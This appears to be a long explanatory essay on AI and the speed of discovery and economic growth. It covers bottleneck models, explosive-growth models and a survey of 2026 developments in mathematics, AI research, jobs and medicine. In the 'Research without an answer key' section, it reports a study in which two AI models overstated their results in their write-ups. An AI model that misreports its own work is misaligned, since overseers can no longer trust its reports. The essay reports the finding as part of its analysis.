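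Suppose a laboratory spends $9 million a year on three stages, $3 million on each. Machines perform one stage and people perform the other two. The time a stage takes, in years, is 1 divided by the millions of dollars spent on it, so each takes a third of a year and the laboratory makes one discovery a year. Now suppose the machines become infinitely good, so their stage takes no time and costs nothing. The laboratory moves the spare $3 million to the two human stages, which then get $4.5 million each and take 0.22 years each. It makes a discovery every 0.44 years, or 2.25 a year.

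That is Jones's first case, in which machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely good at their present tasks. The time saved on the machine stage would by itself raise the rate 1.5 times, and moving the money raises it another 1.5 times. When AI also takes over some human tasks, the speed-up with θ at −1 is

1 ÷ [ρ × (1 − s)]²

The part in square brackets is the share of today's spending that goes to tasks people still do. His four cases follow.

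| What infinitely capable machines do | Share of today's spending on the remaining tasks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the present machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All of the present machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All of these and 25% of the human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| All of these and 90% of the human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

The first case is included because AI can't replace everything that Jones counts as a machine task. Laboratories also spend money on microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings.

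### Why breadth matters more than brilliance

Making machines better at the tasks they already do soon adds little. In Jones's model, machines that became 100 times as good at all their present tasks would make progress 2.04 times as fast, and no further improvement at those tasks could raise that above 2.25. If machines perform half of all tasks today, machines that became only ten times as good but also took over a quarter of the human tasks would make progress about 2.5 times as fast, because they would remove some of the slow stages that remain when machines improve only at their present tasks.

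If machines took over every human task but were no better at the new tasks than they are at their present ones, progress would again be only 2.25 times as fast.

AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks to produce a tenfold speed-up, even if it were infinitely good at them. Amodei forecast such a speed-up in biology, but he also assumed a "virtual biologist" that would perform, direct or improve nearly everything biologists do. So he and Jones disagree less about the value of intelligence than about how many tasks AI will take over. An AI that tells a person which experiment to run has automated the planning, but the person still has to run the experiment.

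The 225-fold figure needs particular caution because it assumes that microscopes, accelerators and buildings also become infinitely productive. If half of the machine spending became no more productive, the remaining share would be 1/6 + 1/15, or 7/30, and the speed-up would fall to about 18-fold.

The results also depend on θ. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones had earlier estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and found a typical value of about −1. But they observed how output varied with the people on a team, and machines may combine with people differently. Jones also points out that a computer takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence that bottlenecks exist, but it doesn't show exactly how strong they are. With θ at −0.5, the 2.25 in the second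 case becomes 3.4. Even if only the slowest task counted, it would be 1.5, because the laboratory could spend its savings from other tasks on that one.

All these figures describe the initial speed-up. Later gains will probably be smaller, since discoveries tend to get harder as a field advances. A gain in one field also does less for the whole economy, or for health, if other fields stay slow, since, for example, someone cured of cancer can still die of heart disease.

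Still, even the smallest speed-up in the table would matter a great deal if it lasted and spread to the whole economy. Productivity growth of 1.8% a year raises living standards about 15-fold in 150 years. Growth of 2.6%, which is 44% faster, raises them nearly 50-fold.

### Models in which the gains level off

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They divide it into an intelligence sector, where people can do the work remotely, and a physical sector, where somebody or something has to be present. Surgery and classroom teaching belong to the physical sector even though they take a lot of thought. A smarter controller can help a car factory waste less steel, but the factory still needs steel to make cars.

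The important number in this model is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and more of one can't make up indefinitely for a lack of the other. Jones's θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, which makes total output roughly

[0.2 × P^(−2/3) + 0.8 × I^(−2/3)]^(−3/2)

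where P is the output of the physical sector and I that of the intelligence sector. The table starts with both at 1 and increases only I. The right-hand column uses an elasticity of 1.33, which they try as an alternative.

| Output of the intelligence sector | Total output if the sectors are complements | Total output if they are substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 487 |
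| Unlimited | 11.2 | Unlimited |

In the first column, the economy levels off only after growing to 11 times its original size, so "saturation" needn't mean that AI has a small effect. That limit depends heavily on the physical sector's weight of 0.2, which Kording and Marinescu chose for illustration. With their highest value, 0.35, the economy would level off at less than five times its original size.

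The elasticity is also uncertain because nobody has measured it for these two sectors. Kording and Marinescu instead used an estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing. They also cite Terman's gifted children and the Swedish top earners to argue that returns to intelligence fall, but, for the reasons given earlier, both are weak evidence.

Charles Jones, a different economist from Benjamin, reaches much lower figures with Christopher Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and output in all the others stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of national income and the elasticity is σ, total output rises to

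[1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

times its previous level. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would add only about 2% to output. They also consider automating cognitive work worth a third of national income. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by 18%. With 0.5 it would rise by 50%, and with 0.75 it would more than triple. These figures leave out the gains from moving workers and money to the slow tasks, which account for part of the 2.25 in Benjamin Jones's model.

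Jones and Tonetti find the same advantage of breadth in American history. If businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but used them only for the tasks already automated by then, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. However, they used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks firms had automated, and they call their numbers preliminary. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, their evidence that machines improved much faster than workers mostly disappears.

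### Models in which growth explodes

A similar model can produce the opposite result. In the late 2010s, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that bottlenecks could hold growth down, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research. Today, growth is limited partly because a richer economy can buy more machines but can't buy a larger population of researchers. If machines did all the research and built more machines, that limit would disappear.

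Whether progress then speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability also doubles the amount of research it can do in a year, and the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If each requires three times as much, the second takes 18 months and progress slows. Real growth can't become infinite, but the calculation shows how a feedback loop could produce very rapid change before something else stopped it.

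Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds, based on judgement rather than measurement, that different loops could sustain acceleration by themselves. The odds are about 50% for AI improving its own software, 65% for AI improving chip technology and 80% for AI helping to make more chips.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model that combines such technological loops with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors made growth explode within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent explosive growth in the model if automation spread to further tasks fast enough. The researchers call the simulation simple and based it on trends in AI progress, so its timing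 depends on those trends continuing.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They judged explosive growth by the end of the century about as likely as not if AI could do nearly all work, and found that many of the opposing arguments lacked numbers.

Jones and Tonetti's own model can also produce explosive growth. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. But if people always have to do 5% of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, even infinitely productive machines in the other 95% would raise output only about 3.6 times. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people got better at the remaining work. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones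 2026) concludes that AI would have to automate the vast majority of bottleneck tasks before growth accelerated much.

### Substitution, robots and experiments

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to the weight that economists give to bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that some arguments against explosive growth may need an elasticity of substitution lower than the values economists often report for capital and labour. These models have a ceiling as long as the elasticity is below 1 and people have to do even a few essential tasks, and the elasticity affects how high that ceiling is. If machines can do everything, the ceiling disappears. The most important question is therefore whether any essential tasks will stay out of machines' reach, and a study of past substitution can't answer it.

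Robots matter more than their present share of the economy suggests. Trammell and Korinek's review of the research found that automating all production, so that machines could make more machines, would dramatically raise growth, but that automating research alone might not. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of an average industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and that the decline is slowing. The price of having AI do a given task halves roughly every six months, so it falls by the same proportion in little more than a year.

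Their simulations therefore hold physical capital fixed while AI grows, which is reasonable for a few years. If AI made robots much cheaper, as Amodei expects, physical output would also grow and raise the ceiling. If robot prices kept falling at a rate similar to AI prices, that would be strong evidence against the saturation forecast.

Benjamin Jones's model is too optimistic about AI in one respect, because it leaves out the minimum time that some experiments take. In the laboratory example, more money always makes the remaining stages faster, but no budget can make a five-year study of a drug's side effects finish in one year.

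But a fixed wait doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of progress. If AI designed ten times as many good drugs and each still spent six years in trials, patients would see no difference for six years and then get ten times as many new drugs, provided there were enough trial volunteers and staff. The wait slows progress far more when each discovery depends on the one before. Five successive treatments, each based on the trial results of the previous one, would take 30 years in trials alone. Amodei thinks most major discoveries in biology don't depend on each other this way, and his forecast of a compressed century relies heavily on that assumption.

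### Where institutions enter the equations

None of these models has a separate symbol for institutions. Some effects of institutions appear as tasks. For example, Benjamin Jones lists Census Bureau approval and a disclosure review among the steps of an economics project that uses American government data. Other effects are implicit in the share of tasks that machines perform, since a law can require a human doctor or judge even if AI could do the work. Jones and Tonetti's general productivity term includes the waste from using people and capital in the wrong places, which bad rules can cause. Kording and Marinescu mention "institutional inertia" as a reason for slow adoption but leave it out of their calculations.

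A small extension of Jones's model shows why this matters. Suppose infinitely capable AI could do all research tasks, but the law required people to do the tasks that account for 20% of today's spending. With θ at −1, progress would be 25 times as fast as now (1 ÷ 0.2²). If a reform halved the reserved share to 10%, progress would be 100 times as fast as now. If AI took over only the tasks in that 10%, and people and ordinary machines still did everything else, progress would be 1.23 times as fast as now. Good rules and machine intelligence are complements in this model, so a reform that seems barely worth the political effort today could become very valuable.

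That makes it risky to treat institutions as fixed for more than a few years. Governments would have a growing reason to change rules that delay useful discoveries, but people who benefit from those rules would also have more to lose, and governments may add new rules. Kording and Marinescu suggest that slower automation, or taxes on virtual substitutes for in-person services, could protect wages. Either policy would change numbers that their model takes as given.

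AI could also make some existing rules less of an obstacle without anyone changing them. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. The number of patients required falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with twice the benefit needs about a quarter as many. He points out that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. But the pandemic gave governments unusual reasons to hurry and to pay for large trials, and even for a very effective drug, trials need many patients and long follow-up to detect rare or delayed harms.

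## What highly capable AI had changed by late 2026

In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that AI models had memorised almost every known fact but, as far as he knew, had never made a discovery. By the end of 2026, AI had settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes Patel to show how recent the change is.

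By late 2026, AI companies could supply high-quality reasoning in bulk, while laboratories, hospitals, firms and laws had mostly not changed. This makes 2025 and 2026 a first direct test of what extra reasoning adds when other inputs stay roughly the same. The test is imperfect because AI reached every rich country at about the same time, leaving no comparison group, and because AI systems differ from people in patience and speed as well as reasoning ability.

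### Proofs of famous conjectures

Mathematics depends on little besides reasoning, so if a shortage of reasoning ability holds back progress in any field, it should do so there. A computer can check a finished proof line by line if it is written in the programming language Lean.

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with one prompt each. Zvi (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the prompt told the model to aim for a full solution even if the problem was open. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. One manuscript proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open question about prime numbers.

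The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About nine problems in ten yielded nothing. If the failures used as much computing as the successes, each result took about 32 hours (4,000 problems × 3 hours ÷ 372 results), which is less than a working week. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

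In November the startup Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits the advantage of quantum computers on certain yes-or-no questions. The Quantum Insider reported that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude.

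Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which formulas computers can evaluate quickly. For a grid of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In a large grid, both involve a huge number of products. A well-known shortcut makes the determinant easy to compute, but the proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut built from additions and multiplications.

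### How much was reasoning and how much was patience

A machine could produce results like these by reasoning better than mathematicians do, or by trying more ideas than they have time for. An earlier success looked more like the second. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians who had worked on the conjecture believed it and tried to prove it. Thomas Bloom, who reviewed the model's output, credited "superhuman levels of patience" along with wide technical knowledge, in a comment quoted in Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*. The model used no new technique, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*.

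The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* adds that a mathematician then got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to find the same result. That suggests the older model could have found it if someone had asked, though a counterexample is easier to find once people know one exists.

Repeated attempts can make up for weaker reasoning when a computer can check the answers. Suppose one model has a 63% chance of proving a theorem at the first attempt, and a weaker model has a 0.1% chance. If the weaker model makes 1,000 independent attempts, it too has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But if it would never produce the necessary idea, its chance per attempt is zero, and more attempts won't help.

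Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every October result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, so the results are hard to explain by long search on each problem. OpenAI did search across problems, though, by trying thousands and publishing the successes. Its September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, took much more effort. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* describes a large swarm of agents and reported computing costs in the millions of dollars.

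The Riemann proof has the most detailed account of who did what. Alpöge and Claude worked on it for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). In the announcement reprinted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he chose the approach, which combined two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting. He says Claude then supplied steps that astonished him and far outpaced him near the end.

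In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says he found many familiar ideas in October's weaker result but thought, at first glance, that the full proof used quite different ones. So the proof seems to have needed excellent reasoning, but it also needed weeks of work and 17 million lines of Lean. Anthropic supplied both the reasoning and the sustained work, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. Giving an older model the same six weeks and the same mathematician would be a fairer test of how much the better reasoning mattered.

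The new records for factoring large numbers are a clearer case of persistence. RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can split a certain large number into its two prime factors. Since 2020, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had been 829 bits long. In September 2026 Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored one of 862 bits, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one of 896. By the usual formula, factoring an 896-bit number takes six or seven times as much computation as factoring an 829-bit one. According to PostQuantum.com, Lu's and Weis's AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and then used idle machines. Neither record needed a new idea in number theory. Skilled programmers could have done the same work, but apparently nobody had thought it worth the time.

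A discovery can also be remarkable without being useful yet. Mathematicians use an exponent to measure how hard it is to multiply large grids of numbers, and a lower exponent means less work. Between 1990 and 2024 they reduced the best proven value from 2.3755 to 2.3713. In October OpenAI's model reduced it to 2.25, a drop about 29 times as large as the one over those 34 years. According to Zvi, nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

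### Research without an answer key

AI did much worse when it had to decide what was worth trying. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had never seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

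In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and asked the original authors to review what the agents wrote. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for running models, plus computing credits. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. The agents read the literature, built the software and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they did poorly at choosing hypotheses and recognising dead ends.

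The agents also judged badly when to persist. Their review tools flagged many of the flaws that human reviewers later found, yet the agents continued in the same unpromising directions. Both spent less than half their money, and one declared its project finished seven hours early.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers may have judged answers that differed from their own too harshly. But a test by the company Prime Intellect supports the same conclusion. None of its agents produced a fundamentally new training method, although the newest models chose and ran their experiments much better than the others did.

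These failures seem to conflict with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure, an index of benchmark scores, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

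The index may exaggerate the change, because it covers tasks with easily checked answers and because progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Readers can't properly check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to extracts in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI was helping mainly as an assistant to human researchers and made few fully independent contributions.

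Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could replace a research team, while METR measured how much faster a team works with them, which largely resolves the conflict between their results. The models at Anthropic were also newer than those Kirgis and colleagues used, so part of the difference may already be out of date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents could complete alone rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. Their success was uneven. They completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code for running finished models.

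Anthropic's employees said their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but the figure could be compatible with a twofold acceleration. If half of a project became 12 times as fast and the other half stayed the same, the project would take 0.54 of its former time (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12), making it about 1.8 times as fast. The slow half would limit the overall speed, as it does in Benjamin Jones's model of research.

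The employees may also be wrong. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR couldn't complete the follow-up, partly because so many programmers now refused to work without AI.

By August 2026, discovery outside the AI companies had accelerated in some fields but not in others. METR's survey of public records found the sharpest rise in software security. Developers of OpenSSL, which protects much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in 2025 and 39 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. Across all software, the number of disclosed flaws grew by 45% in half a year, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by only 10%. METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms. That finding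 soon went out of date for one of them, the matrix-multiplication exponent, which OpenAI's model cut sharply two months later.

### Jobs and productivity

AI had changed most people's lives far less than it had changed mathematics. Noah Smith wrote on Noahpinion that American productivity growth was decent but not amazing, and that he saw no significant disruption to employment. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America, though hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000 that month.

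Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. The bank also estimated that construction jobs linked to data centres were 319,000 above trend.

Layoff announcements are a poor guide to how AI affected employment. A company that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI, and a company that stops recruiting graduates has no layoffs to announce. The count still makes it unlikely that AI had caused mass unemployment by late 2026. It doesn't rule out serious harm in a few occupations, and Goldman saw AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design and customer service.

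The effect is small partly because employers and clients need whole jobs done. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Suppose each project has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A success rate of 2.5% then means getting each step right 83% of the time, and 16.1% means 91%. To complete nine projects in ten, the AI would need to get each step right 99.5% of the time. An employer could therefore see steady improvement for years and still need a person for the work, until the last few points of reliability make a large difference all at once.

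Productivity statistics would also take years to show a moderate effect. Suppose AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, the smallest speed-up that Benjamin Jones considers. If growth normally varies by about one percentage point from year to year, a two-year average is uncertain by about 0.7 points, nearly as large as the effect itself. Economists would need six or seven years of data to be reasonably sure of the change. Two years of ordinary growth are therefore evidence against explosive growth, but hardly any evidence against a gain of this size.

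### Better diagnoses and slow trials

Medicine is the clearest case of a field where AI is capable but institutions change slowly. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while the doctors, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%.

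Hospitals normally send their hardest cases to specialists, so the comparison with generalists may overstate the benefit there. The gap on emergency cases is more impressive. But a simulated patient answers every question, and the right diagnosis helps a real patient only if somebody orders the tests and provides the treatment. Even with more accurate diagnosis, hospitals still have to settle who is liable for mistakes, and insurers have to decide whether to pay.

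Drug developers have to wait for clinical trials to learn how much AI has helped. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 80–90% of these drugs passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. About 40% passed the second phase, which looks for signs that a drug works. That is close to the usual rate, though few drugs had got that far. AI seems to have helped chemists design better molecules more than it helped biologists choose the right targets in the body.

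Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company had a candidate in about 18 months. Human testing began in 2021, and the phase 2 results appeared in 2025. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues reported on 71 patients who took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The volume of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20 in the placebo group. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so this is only a promising sign, and larger and longer trials are needed to confirm it.

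Smith quotes the biotechnology writer Ruxandra Teslo, who finds the world "weirdly unchanged" and blames governance and other frictions, and he contrasts this with the idea that intelligence has diminishing returns. Microsoft's results support Teslo's explanation. Its system could not have beaten doctors by 33 to 47 percentage points if diagnosis were already near the limit of what intelligence can do, so the harder part is getting such answers into use. Her explanation fits drug trials less well, because even under perfect rules doctors would have to wait to see whether patients' lungs improved.

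### Conferences and prizes change their rules

Some institutions adapted within months. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, faced a flood of papers that their authors might not understand. For its 2027 meeting, it limited each author to five submissions, made the submissions public under the authors' names, and required a video of an author explaining the work. It let authors and reviewers use AI. The organisers set out their reasons in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*. Submissions still rose from about 800 to 1,665.

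These rules address a new shortage of referees' time. AI has made proofs easier to produce, but referees have no more hours than before, and a busy referee can't easily tell whether an author understands a proof. Combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, is under the same pressure. METR found that monthly preprints in the field roughly doubled between January and July 2026. This growth doesn't necessarily mean that each paper adds more knowledge. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) analysed preprints up to June and found no more theorems, figures or tables per paper than before.

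The blog post *Slopocalypse* argues that mathematicians reward people for solving problems only because solutions usually bring new understanding. A machine can produce a solution before people gain that understanding. Even Alpöge, for example, doesn't yet understand every argument in the Riemann proof. Anyone can use the theorem at once, and many earlier results that assumed the hypothesis are now proved. But if the proof's main value lies in new methods, mathematicians must first extract them from 17 million lines of code.

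The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, had not decided by early December whether to pay. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, saying that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". The institute also waits at least two years for mathematicians to accept a proof. Conferences and prizes are fairly easy to change, though, because a small committee can do it and few people lose money, while licensing laws and hospital payment systems have many more defenders.

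### The delay before electricity raised productivity

The economic historian Paul David examined a similar delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his power station in New York in 1882. In 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity then grew rapidly in the 1920s, about 40 years after the station opened.

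The early motors worked well enough, but a steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners built several storeys around it. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor saved some fuel and changed little else. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, usually in new single-storey buildings. Few owners would scrap a factory that still made money, so they spent much of the delay waiting for old ones to wear out.

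ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which puts AI in late 2026 about where electric power was in 1886. Someone looking for electricity's effect on productivity that year would have found none, but would have been wrong to conclude that it would never have one. They would have been just as likely to find no effect from an invention that never amounted to anything. Four years without major change therefore count against forecasts that superhuman reasoning would transform society within months, but barely help distinguish a technology that will transform society slowly from one that will disappoint. They also don't test Amodei's forecast for biology, which allowed 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI.

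Electric motors spread through factories for two decades before productivity surged. AI could raise productivity sooner, because a firm can install new software in an afternoon and AI might help redesign the firm's work, which a motor could not do. But retraining staff and winning over regulators still take time, so the share of firms that have reorganised their main work around AI would probably be an earlier sign of its economic effect than national statistics.
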